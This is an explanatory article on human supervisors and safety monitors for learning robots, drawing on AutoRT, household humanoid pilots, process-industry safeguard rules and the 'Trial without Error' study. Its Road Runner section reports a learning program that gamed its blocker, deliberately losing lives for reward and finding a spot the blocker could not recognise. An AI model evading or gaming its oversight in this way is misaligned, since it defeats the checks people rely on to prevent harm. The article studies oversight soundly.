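# Human supervisors for autonomous robots: what a "buddy" or overseer can and cannot guarantee

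## What is a buddy or supervisor arrangement for a robot?

In a supervisor arrangement, a person watches what a robot does, corrects it and can stop it. Engineers first worked on such arrangements for remotely controlled machines in places too dangerous for people. In 2026, companies that put humanoid robots into homes and factories rely on them. The person may stand next to a single machine, sit at a screen in another city, or read the robot's logs the next morning. "Buddy" is an everyday term for one person assigned to one robot, and isn't standard in robotics.

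### What testing leaves open

Most industrial robots repeat a program that an engineer wrote, but a learning robot's behaviour changes with data or experience, during training or after its owner puts it to work. The American company 1X claims in a press release that the software of its household humanoid, NEO, improves from data that the robots collect.

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In symbols, a = π_θ(s), where s is the input from cameras and other sensors, a is the movement command, and θ is a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't set θ by hand. An intervention is any act by a supervisor that blocks or corrects a movement, takes over control, or stops the robot.

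Testing before release cannot establish how often a robot will fail in its owner's home. F(θ, D) is the share of attempts on which a policy with settings θ fails under conditions D, which cover the rooms, objects, lighting and people around the robot. The maker measures F(θ₀, D_test), but the failure rate in the owner's home is F(θ₁, D_home). If the robot goes on learning, θ₁ differs from θ₀, and nobody has tested the policy that is now running. A maker can avoid this by freezing θ at release and testing every update before sending it out, but D_home can still differ from D_test because no test programme contains every kitchen.

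New conditions can greatly affect how well a robot performs. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that sent one-armed mobile robots through four office buildings to attempt tasks that a language model proposed. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts. In 936 of these, the robot used RT-2, an existing learned policy, and succeeded 4.7% of the time. The researchers attributed this to surroundings, objects and navigation demands that differed from RT-2's training, and they ran it less often as a result. Good results in one setting were therefore a poor guide to the next, although the failure rate is not an accident rate, because failing to pick up a sponge usually harms nobody. The Italian scholars Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini based an argument about responsibility on this kind of unpredictability. The practical response has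 been to keep a person in attendance after a robot's release.

### Where the person is and what the person does

In the closest arrangement, the person stands beside one robot with a stop button in reach. This person needs no data link and sees the room directly, including a child who comes up behind the robot's cameras. This arrangement requires one worker for every robot, and that worker may be standing within the robot's reach.

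A remote supervisor can watch through one robot's cameras and be ready to control its movements directly, which roboticists call teleoperation. The supervisor cannot see anything outside the cameras' view and loses control if the link fails. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its operator disconnected. A robot that depends on a remote operator needs a safe state, a condition in which it can be left alone without causing harm, such as standing still with its load supported.

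One person at a distance may also oversee many robots without driving any of them. Each robot works alone until its software signals a problem, and the person then answers a question or chooses a course of action. Robotaxi companies use this arrangement, which is called remote assistance. It is robot-gated, meaning the software triggers the call for help. In a human-gated arrangement, the person decides when to step in and therefore has to keep watch. The protection from robot-gated supervision is limited by how well the software detects problems, including ones its designers did not foresee.

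Finally, someone may review the recordings after the work is over. The reviewer cannot prevent anything that was recorded, but can prevent it from happening again by changing the policy or withdrawing the robot. Many companies will combine this review with one of the live arrangements, since the recordings also serve as training data.

### Guard, teacher, and the person who answers

A supervisor can have three jobs. A guard keeps the robot from doing harm now. A teacher changes what the robot will do later, through demonstrations and corrections. Someone also has to answer for the outcome by explaining it, bearing the blame or paying the damages. There is evidence that a person can do one of these jobs well without covering the others.

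In AutoRT, the same people drove robots to produce demonstrations and watched over robots running autonomously. Ahn and colleagues prioritized producing many demonstrations and accepted that people might therefore assist the autonomous robots less often.

Skilled operators do not necessarily produce good training data. Human operators succeeded on 82% of the attempts they drove. When the researchers added only these human-driven episodes to the training data of an older policy, RT-1, it still failed all 24 attempts to pick up objects from unfamiliar heights, and it completed 2 of 10 wiping tasks, up from 1 of 10. When they also added the robots' autonomous episodes, it completed 3 of 24 and 3 of 10. The samples are tiny, and the project aimed for varied data more than high success rates, so the results support only the modest point that training on a competent operator's episodes can improve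 a policy very little.

Some companies plan the operator's jobs in sequence. At the Swiss firm Embodied AI (2026), an operator first controls the factory humanoid, AIR, while the company records every run. It trains its software on the recordings until the robot can do the task alone, typically within a month by the company's account. The operator then stays on hand for situations the robot has not met before. By then the job has changed from continuous driving to waiting, and the first month may not prepare the operator for that.

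The person accountable for a robot may be nowhere near it. A director can accept full responsibility for a fleet without being able to stop any of the machines. An operator who presses the stop button in time has acted as a guard, whether or not a law or contract makes that operator liable.

### From supervisory control to "Supervised Autonomy"

Much of the early research on teleoperation dates from the 1960s, when the nuclear industry needed machines that could work where people could not. Under direct control, the operator continuously sends commands and watches their effect, so they are responsible for both the task and the machine's safety. Under supervisory control, a person gives occasional instructions while a computer on the machine runs the fast loop of sensing and movement. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described this approach at length in a 1992 book. Supervisory control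 copes better with delay, because a slow radio link holds up the next instruction but does not disturb the robot's balance or braking.

In *Supervised Autonomy*, Cheng and Zelinsky (2001) turned this into a design for a small wheeled robot with a camera. Their framework had five components. "Self-preservation" moved collision avoidance from the user to the robot. "Instructive feedback" gave the user the same video that the robot's vision system received. "Qualitative instructions" were commands such as "Go Forward" or "Go Between", and "qualitative explanations" were a plain log of what the robot had done. The "user interface" was a touch screen with a stop button. If the robot lost sight of its landmark, it stopped and notified the operator, an early form of the robot-gated call. In the demonstration, a user who did not already know the layout guided the robot from one room to another with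 seven instructions.

The division of labour was meant to improve safety. Cheng and Zelinsky pointed to two earlier touch-screen systems that would have driven into a wall or other obstacle on command. They also criticised planning a robot's actions in simulation first, because the plan is only as good as the model and doesn't account for events the model leaves out. The same objection applies to release testing today.

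However, their robot did not learn. Engineers had designed its behaviours, so a user who had seen "Keep To" follow one wall had good reason to expect it to do the same at the next. The on-board collision avoidance was also a fixed routine that the designers understood. When a robot learns, the supervisor's experience goes out of date whenever the policy changes. If the robot also learns to avoid collisions, the supervisor has to supervise that behaviour too, even though it was meant to relieve them.

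### AutoRT, Tau Robotics and NEO

AutoRT is now a historical case, but its rules are unusually explicit. At least one person had to supervise with every robot in line of sight, unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Each person looked after three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones, which moved less and so were easier to watch. The robots paused automatically when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and staff could disengage them with a physical emergency stop. People also removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle.

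The line-of-sight rule lets a person see each robot but cannot ensure that the person is looking at the right one. A supervisor of three robots could spend up to about a third of the attempts driving one of them, presumably with little attention left for the other two.

People also screened tasks before any robot moved. Of 259 sampled tasks that the language model proposed, 31 were unsafe or impossible. An automatic filter, another prompted language model, rejected 17 of these, and the human operators refused the other 14. This is good evidence that the filter was not enough by itself, and Ahn and colleagues concluded that some human supervision was necessary. It is weaker evidence about autonomous operation, because all 14 tasks were intended for a human driver, who would have read them anyway.

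According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Tau Robotics began a pilot programme in San Francisco in 2026, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid robot cleans people's homes for $30 an hour. Technicians wearing virtual-reality goggles see through the robot's cameras, supervise the software and step in when the robot gets stuck. Alexander Koch, the chief executive, said that people still do most of the directing, including where the robot should vacuum. The technicians also watch that robots and residents do not get too close, and can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor.

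Lying down is a sensible safe state for a robot that could otherwise fall over, but the robot still has to lower its heavy body to the floor. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids can fall and may thrash about as they try to get up. Lying down presumably protects a bystander only if the technician orders it early enough and the floor is clear. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

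1X's NEO also has a remote person in a headset, but that person does a different job. The company's product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works autonomously by default. For a chore outside its abilities, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely while the software learns from the session. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account from 2026, explains that the expert can connect only after the owner books a time and then admits them by voice or in the app. It also says that light rings in place of the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the owner can end a session at any time.

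These privacy protections also affect safety, because no expert watches while NEO works by itself. The expert's role is to teach the robot and to take over control when needed. When NEO is working autonomously, safety depends on its soft body, the areas the owner has marked off limits, an initial block on cooking, and whoever is at home or looking at the app. 1X also promises to blur people in the expert's view, which may make it harder for the expert to judge what a person near the robot is about to do.

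How much NEO does alone has been disputed since 1X opened orders in October 2025. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, gave the price as $20,000 or $499 a month. SlashGear reports that in a *Wall Street Journal* test that month, a human operator controlled everything the robot did. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, wrote that he had yet to see any humanoid finish a household chore from start to end. In January 2026, 1X presented a new model and showed NEO ironing a shirt and watering plants, although SMARTmania notes that the software needed twelve seconds to compute five seconds of movement. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as a robot on sale that is controlled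 by an operator in a headset.

1X began producing Neo in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026, and the first robots went to its own employees. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company planned to reach private customers by the end of the year. SMARTmania expects the first American households to show whether the need for experts really declines.

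### What "guarantee" can mean

When a company or researcher says that supervision guarantees safety, they may mean that they have proved it, measured it, or promised to take responsibility for the result.

A safety proof shows that a particular harm cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. For example, a wheeled robot may have a runtime safety monitor, an automatic check that overrides the learned policy when the robot nears a defined limit. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration b, the robot needs a distance of vt + v²/2b to stop. This is 0.45 metres at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A monitor that always triggers braking at a greater distance will keep the robot from hitting a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy has learned, as long as the sensor detects the obstacle and the floor gives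 the wheels enough grip. The proof does not cover moving obstacles, such as a running child. No comparable proof covers the instructions given to AutoRT's language models, and Ahn and colleagues said that such models carry no guarantees on safety, even with correct prompts.

A measured rate is how often something went right under particular conditions. Embodied AI claims 98% reliability on a cable-handling task, against a customer's target of 90%. At that rate, a robot doing the task once a minute would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. The figure is the company's own and comes from a two-armed factory cell, not the AIR humanoid. It appears to count completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the failures could have hurt someone. Rare accidents are even harder to measure. After n independent trials without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as about 3/n at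 95% confidence, so even 1,000 trials without an accident are compatible with a rate of about three per thousand.

Making a named person or company answerable for a robot provides a different kind of guarantee, closer to a washing machine's warranty. It establishes who must explain an accident and who must pay for it. It may well make the company more careful, but it does not quantify the risk. Koch told CBS News that Tau is still pushing the robot's limits and is "not entirely sure" where they are. A company in that position can still promise to answer for an accident in a customer's kitchen, even though it cannot yet prove that there will be none or say how often to expect one.

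## What has to be true for a supervisor to prevent harm?

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pot of hot soup across a kitchen while a technician watches through its cameras, and a toddler crawls into its path. To prevent an accident, the cameras have to show the toddler, and the technician has to notice her and judge that the robot will not stop or steer around her by itself. The technician has to send the stop command while the robot still has room to stop, and the command has to take effect when it arrives. Finally, the robot needs a safe state to go to. While it is holding a full pot, a sudden halt and a loss of power may both be unsafe.

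Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots use a shorter version of this chain, which *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) summarizes as "detect – think – do". Chambers, who worked for the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that companies claiming an operator as a safeguard often considered only the "detect" step. A technician who can see the toddler but has no working way to stop the robot is an incomplete safeguard in the same way.

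### The chain as a product

The chance that a supervisor prevents harm, once a dangerous event has begun, is the product of six probabilities:

P(prevented) = P(visible) × P(noticed) × P(judged correctly) × P(acted on in time) × P(command works) × P(safe state reached)

Each probability after the first is conditional on every earlier step succeeding. For example, P(noticed) is the share of visible dangers that the supervisor notices.

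In an invented example, the danger is visible and the supervisor notices it 90% of the time. The supervisor judges 90% of those cases correctly and acts in time in 95% of the cases judged correctly. When the supervisor acts in time, the command works and the robot reaches a safe state 99% of the time. The supervisor therefore prevents harm in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 76%, of dangerous events. If one dangerous event occurs per 1,000 hours of operation, the supervisor fails to prevent about 24% of them, and somebody is harmed about once in 4,200 hours, compared with once in 1,000 hours without a supervisor. A company with 100 such robots, each with its own equally good supervisor, would still expect a harmful event about every 42 hours of running the whole fleet.

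The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving a factor that is already close to 1 helps little. A perfect stop button and a perfect safe state would raise the last factor from 0.99 to 1, but would extend the interval between harms only from 4,200 to about 4,340 hours. Raising the first factor from 0.9 to 0.99 would extend it to about 6,170 hours.

A company can easily get the wrong result from this formula if it uses figures from separate tests. It may test the stop button on a quiet afternoon with a good connection and find that it works 99% of the time. But the company needs to know how often the button works during dangerous events, and some of those begin because the connection has failed. The supervisor then loses both the picture and the stop command, and the factor for the command may be close to zero.

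### What the person needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold. "Causal power" means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. "Epistemic access" means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. "Self-control" means being able to choose an action and carry it through, and "fitting intentions" means wanting to do the job properly. The conditions overlap with the chain roughly as follows.

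| Step in the chain | How it could fail in the kitchen | Condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is visible | The toddler is behind the robot's cameras | Epistemic access |
| Supervisor notices it | The technician is drowsy or looking at another screen | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Supervisor judges it correctly | The technician expects the robot to steer round her | Epistemic access |
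| Supervisor acts in time | The technician hesitates because a stop would spoil the job | Self-control, fitting intentions; causal power if no time is left |
| Command takes effect | The data link has dropped | Causal power |
| Robot reaches a safe state | The robot stops but falls towards her | Causal power |

A supervisor must also intend to prevent harm, a condition that is easy to leave out of an engineering diagram. A technician may see the danger, have a working stop button and still not press it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also check the hiring software for unfairness, and whose two duties conflict. A technician who must both get the floor vacuumed and keep people safe has a similar conflict. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people may hold back from overriding a system if they must file a report afterwards and doubt they could explain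 their decision well. A robot company that makes its staff justify every stop could therefore discourage stops that would prevent harm.

A "pseudo-option" is a control that only seems to give the supervisor influence, such as a broken stop button or a way to file reports that nobody acts on.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A supervisor who had no means of preventing an accident is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the company put that person's name on a form. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

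Some indirect experimental evidence supports linking power, knowledge and responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a study of a drone crash in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study measured how people perceived their role and did not measure how many crashes a real choice would have prevented. It suggests that supervisors may recognise a pseudo-option when they are given one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but says more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

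Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees but don't say how much a given job requires. The product of probabilities is one way to answer that, if someone can measure the factors. The two approaches differ most on time. To show that a split-second decision can still be self-controlled, Sterz and colleagues describe a person who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button. The example is persuasive about self-control, but a person needs at least a few tenths of a second to react, so the robot would still injure the worker.

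### How far the robot moves before it stops

When a remote supervisor has to stop the robot, the earlier formula for stopping distance also needs a term for the delay on the data link:

d = v × (t_person + t_link) + v²/(2b)

Here t_person is the supervisor's reaction time and t_link the link delay, while v and b are again the speed and the braking deceleration.

If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react and the link adds 0.2 seconds, a robot arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.55 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds another 0.375 metres, for a total of about 2.9 metres. Many arms cannot reach that far, so they would hit anything in their path before the stop took effect.

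Standing next to the robot removes the link delay, but the distance is still about 2.6 metres because most of the delay comes from the person. The main advantage of being there is seeing the danger earlier, before the arm has begun to swing.

A car at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) travels about 23 metres in the same 1.7 seconds. Hard braking at an assumed 7 metres per second squared adds 13 metres, for a total of about 36. Each additional tenth of a second of delay on the link adds 1.3 metres for the car and 15 centimetres for the arm.

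Designers can also run the calculation backwards to find a speed limit. If people may come within half a metre of the arm and a remote supervisor is the only protection, the arm can move no faster than about 0.29 metres per second. This limit would make the robot safer but slow at tasks such as emptying a dishwasher.

The assumed 1.5 seconds suits a person who is already watching with a hand on the control and only has to press it. Someone who has been doing something else must first work out what the picture shows. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports drills at three companies in the process industries, in which a tester handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Average times for the twelve alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes. These times don't include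 noticing the alarm, because the tester told the operator about it.

These operators were carrying out a procedure, so their times would greatly overestimate how long someone needs to press a stop button. The times are more relevant to a remote assistant who has to work out why a robot is stuck and choose its next action. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision alone when the cue is clear and the plant is simple, and ten minutes when the operator has to work out the cause. The longer allowance is based on 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, where operators were given a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40.

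A robot can wait for a supervisor's answer if it is already in a safe state, but not if it is still moving, so it should generally stop before it asks for advice. Reaction times and link delays depend on the screen, the task and the network, so a company has to measure both on its own robots, including when conditions are poor, before it can know what speeds its supervisors can handle.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

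In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed its arms and legs. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, and several engineers tried to restrain it but appeared to struggle to power it down. A columnist in Mint (2026) wrote that staff had to pin it to the floor to switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. Much of the coverage draws on a video that spread online, and the lost connection has not been established as the cause.

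Whatever the cause, the first steps of the chain worked. Everyone in the hall could see the danger, and the staff noticed it at once and judged it correctly. But they had no quick way to make the robot stop, and losing the connection had not put it into a safe state. The Tesla robot that collapsed on camera may have lacked the same protection.

A supervisor cannot stop a robot over a lost link, so the usual remedy is to make the robot stop itself. The control station sends a short signal many times a second, and if several in a row fail to arrive, the robot begins a safe stop. The designer has to choose how long the robot waits, because it may hit somebody if the wait is too long, and every brief dropout will interrupt the work if the wait is too short.

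The Mint columnist wants household robots to have a hardware switch that cuts power to movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software. This would be ideal for a robot already thrashing on the floor, because it can't fall any further. But a standing humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections, so cutting the power would make it fall, perhaps onto the person the switch was meant to protect.

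Cutting the power to a robot arm can also be dangerous. Many arms have brakes that clamp when the power goes off, so the arm stays in place, but a gripper that needs power to hold an object will drop it. If the arm has trapped somebody's hand against a table, the locked brakes will keep the hand there.

HSE's guidance on control systems distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which have to continue to keep a plant safe. Active protection depends heavily on power supplies and other services, and a single fault can disable both it and the equipment it protects. Keeping a humanoid upright, or lowering it gently to the floor, is active protection. It needs a charged battery, working joints and a computer that can still detect the robot's orientation, so an emergency stop for a walking robot relies on some of the parts whose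 failure may have caused the emergency.

A sensible design would include two kinds of stop. In a controlled stop, the robot puts down its load, crouches or lies down, and only then loses power. An immediate stop cuts power at once, for cases where continued movement would be worse than a fall. The supervisor must then choose between them under pressure, so preventing harm depends more on the supervisor's judgement.

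Stopping the robot can also do harm, so the calculation should include unnecessary stops. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example also stops the robot needlessly once in 100 hours, and 1% of those stops hurt somebody. That adds one harm per 10,000 hours, and the average time between harms falls from about 4,200 hours to about 3,000. A supervisor who stops the robot at the slightest doubt is a good safeguard only if stopping is nearly harmless.

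### Covering the first seconds with a runtime safety monitor

No supervisor can intervene in the first few tenths of a second, so something on the robot has to. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, describe a runtime safety monitor for a four-legged robot that goes on learning while it walks through a forest. Their system contains a learned policy and a fixed controller that does not learn. Both calculate an action all the time, and the monitor decides which one reaches the motors:

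a(t) = a_learning(t) if s(t) is in S

a(t) = a_rational(t) if s(t) is not in S

Here s(t) is the robot's measured state at time t, and S is the set of states that the designers have defined as safe. The first action comes from the learned policy and the second from the fixed controller. In the forest, the robot was in S when the nearest obstacle was at least 1.2 metres away and its body height was between 0.15 and 0.45 metres, so a fall would count as leaving S. When the robot returned to S, the learned policy took over again.

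The monitor and fixed controller run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a separate part of the robot's computer, while the learned policy updates 10 to 20 times a second. Even at 200 times a second, the monitor would check the robot 340 times in the 1.7 seconds the remote supervisor needs to stop the arm.

Under this rule the fixed controller takes over only after the robot has crossed a limit, so the limit must leave room to recover. If we assume the robot needs 0.05 seconds to respond and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, 1.2 metres is enough for it to stop before a stationary obstacle at speeds up to about 2.5 metres per second.

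In one experiment, the robot made 20 consecutive trips while learning to turn camera input directly into movement. It completed 19 of them and never fell or hit anything. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true rate of falls or collisions as high as about 14% per trip. The trips alone therefore cannot show that the system can "strictly assure" safety, as Cai and colleagues claim from a related navigation test.

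In the comparison, the robot lost its balance or collided on nine or ten of 20 trips with each of three earlier systems designed to tolerate faults in a learned policy. The systems differed in how they learned as well as in how they protected the robot, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference in results. Still, it is good evidence that a fallback can prevent harm only if it can rescue the robot from the situations the learned policy gets it into.

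The one unsuccessful trip ended in a "dead zone", an area that the robot can physically enter but can't safely handle. Neither condition in S identifies such an area, so a robot can walk into one at normal height, with every obstacle more than 1.2 metres away, without triggering a switch by the monitor.

Homes contain many dangers that limits on speed, force and distance would not prevent. A robot might put a plastic bowl on a hot hob, or pour bleach into a container that somebody drinks from. The owner could have engineers add a limit for each new danger, but only after somebody has thought of it.

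Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, recognised a related difficulty in the international standards of the time. Under TS 15066, a specification for robots working beside people that the standards body ISO was then drafting, experts would assess the finished robot, workplace and task before use. This approach assumed that they could predict and counter every hazardous condition in advance. A robot that learns new tasks from its human co-workers doesn't fit that assumption, because those tasks don't exist when the experts assess it.

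Eder and colleagues suggested doing part of the assessment while the robot is in use, with monitors built from written safety requirements. A monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now rather than everything it might do, which removes much of the need to predict the robot's behaviour. But somebody still has to predict what would be harmful and put it into a form that a computer can check.

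A person can often recognise a danger that nobody has written down, and many such dangers develop slowly enough for the person to intervene. A plastic bowl left on a hob, for example, takes a while to melt. It is therefore reasonable to assign fast, measurable dangers to an automatic monitor and slow, unlisted ones to the supervisor, but neither will catch a danger that is both fast and unlisted.

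### How much credit a human response earns

The process industries have long had to decide how far a plant may rely on a person responding to an alarm. Their engineers use layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, which starts from how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails:

frequency of harm = frequency of the event × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second safeguard fails) × …

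Engineers call the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed its probability of failure on demand. For the supervisor in the invented example, this is about 0.24. Adding a runtime monitor that catches nine out of ten of the same dangerous events lengthens the interval between harms from about 4,200 hours to about 42,000, if the monitor's failures are unrelated to the supervisor's. A full analysis also includes factors such as whether anybody is present.

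That tenfold gain depends on the monitor and the supervisor being independent of each other. If both rely on one camera, a smear of soup on the lens can make both fail. According to Chambers, HSE does not count an operator as an independent safeguard if the operator relies on the same sensor as the plant's ordinary control system or has other demands on their time. An AutoRT supervisor who was driving one robot while responsible for two others would probably not count, because driving is another demand on their time.

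Bridges and colleagues also say that if an operator's mistake starts the dangerous event, an analyst may not assume that the same operator will correct it, because the tiredness or confusion behind the mistake may still be there. In teleoperation, this means that a technician who is steering a robot when it heads for the toddler cannot also count as the safeguard against their own steering errors.

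HSE typically assumes that an operator who does qualify will fail one time in ten in a well-designed system. It says that a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm with a human response as "low integrity" if it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety system under a stricter standard, BS EN 61511. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a report that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, also allows a factor of ten at most when the alarm comes through the plant's normal control system.

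These figures are conventions for deciding how much a company may claim, and they don't come from observing robot supervisors. In the drills that Bridges and colleagues report, operators passed all 98 tests. If the tests were independent, the pooled results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because each was tested only 5 to 12 times, and it takes 29 consecutive successes to establish, at 95% confidence, that a response fails less than one time in ten. Bridges and colleagues argue for pooling because operators responded much alike across alarms. That is plausible for trained staff following written procedures, but the drills didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm, and operators holding a test card knew there was no real danger.

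A robot supervisor would have trouble meeting the conditions for even this modest credit. Bridges and colleagues accept the one-in-ten figure on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The operator must also have explicit instructions, not need other people's help, and be able to see whether the response is working. If there is less time, the company has to justify the figure by calculation or tests.

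Bridges and colleagues' method starts from an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for practice, stress, available time and other conditions. For someone who practises a response once a year, with everything else normal, it gives a failure probability of about 0.02. If the time is "barely adequate", the method multiplies this by ten, which puts it above 0.1, and the method then doesn't count the response as a safeguard. Bridges and colleagues work for a consultancy that developed the method partly from its own data, so the exact multipliers deserve some caution. But it is hard to dispute that less time makes failure more likely, and a robot supervisor often has only seconds.

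They also give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault. This is a problem for learning robots, because unforeseen behaviour is one of the main reasons to supervise them. The supervisor can avoid diagnosis if one response is safe in every situation, and then only has to recognise that something looks wrong and press the button. A slow, wheeled floor cleaner comes close to this, because it can stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone. A humanoid halfway down a staircase with a pot of hot soup may not have a safe response. Stopping, continuing and lying down could each injure somebody, so the supervisor has to work out which is least dangerous.

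## What is gained when a person watches every step of the learning?

A learning robot is likely to be most dangerous early in training, before it has learned which movements cause harm. In reinforcement learning, it learns this by trying them. The software takes an action, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Such trial and error is acceptable in a video game but not in a kitchen with a toddler on the floor. A person who watches every step can block the worst attempts, and developers can train the robot on the record of what that person blocked or corrected.

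### A veto on every action

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested the strictest form of this arrangement. They wanted a program to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as anything the supervisor considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian.

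At every step, the program proposes an action a in the current state s, and the person sees the proposal before the program acts. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the program receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. Otherwise the action goes ahead. The system stores each pair (s, a) with a label for whether the person blocked it.

The researchers then use these labels to train a blocker, a program that vetoes dangerous actions by imitating the supervisor's decisions. The blocker scores each proposed action and vetoes any that score above a threshold. A low threshold lets few dangerous actions through but also stops many harmless ones, so the researchers start low and raise it until the program it oversees can learn its task. When the blocker performs well on examples withheld from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

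Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, defining a catastrophe for each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers supervised for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

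Programs that trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Programs overseen first by the supervisor and then by the blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but did not reach the target of zero.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, so the supervisor needed no skill at the games. Many physical accidents can't be prevented that late. When a humanoid carrying a full pot begins to tip over on a staircase, it may have made the decisive mistake several steps earlier.

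The researchers also tested whether a program could learn to avoid catastrophes from large penalties alone, with nobody blocking its actions. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. A program that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 games. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help, but the attempts stopped when the researchers also switched off further learning. A robot that keeps learning in someone's home could lose a safety lesson in the same way, which is a good reason to keep a blocker or a person in place after it seems to have learned.

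### How Road Runner defeated the blocker

An early version of the Road Runner blocker worked well for most of the training, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of a program with no oversight.

The program had learned to lose a life at the right moment so that it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the harder second level. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The blocker had presumably been trained on too few images like this to recognise the danger.

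Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker. The retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, so some of the earlier blocker's failures had come from the supervisors' errors.

A blocker can pass its test on withheld examples and still fail this way, because the test contains only situations that came up while the person was watching. A program in training keeps trying new actions, and if one gets past the blocker and earns a reward, the program will learn to repeat it. The Pong blocker worked even on a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But "too close to the bottom of the screen" is about as simple as a danger can be, and a kitchen has more varied dangers than Road Runner does.

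### Why rare dangers cost more to learn

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time C that a person must spend watching before there is enough data to train a blocker:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time the person takes to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, N_cat was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

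The product of the first two terms is the average time between attempted catastrophes, and the person has to wait through that interval 120 times. In Pong, the interval was about two minutes at first, because the untrained program kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. A supervisor who started with a program that already avoided the zone this reliably would have to watch for 110 days without a break to teach the blocker the same simple rule.

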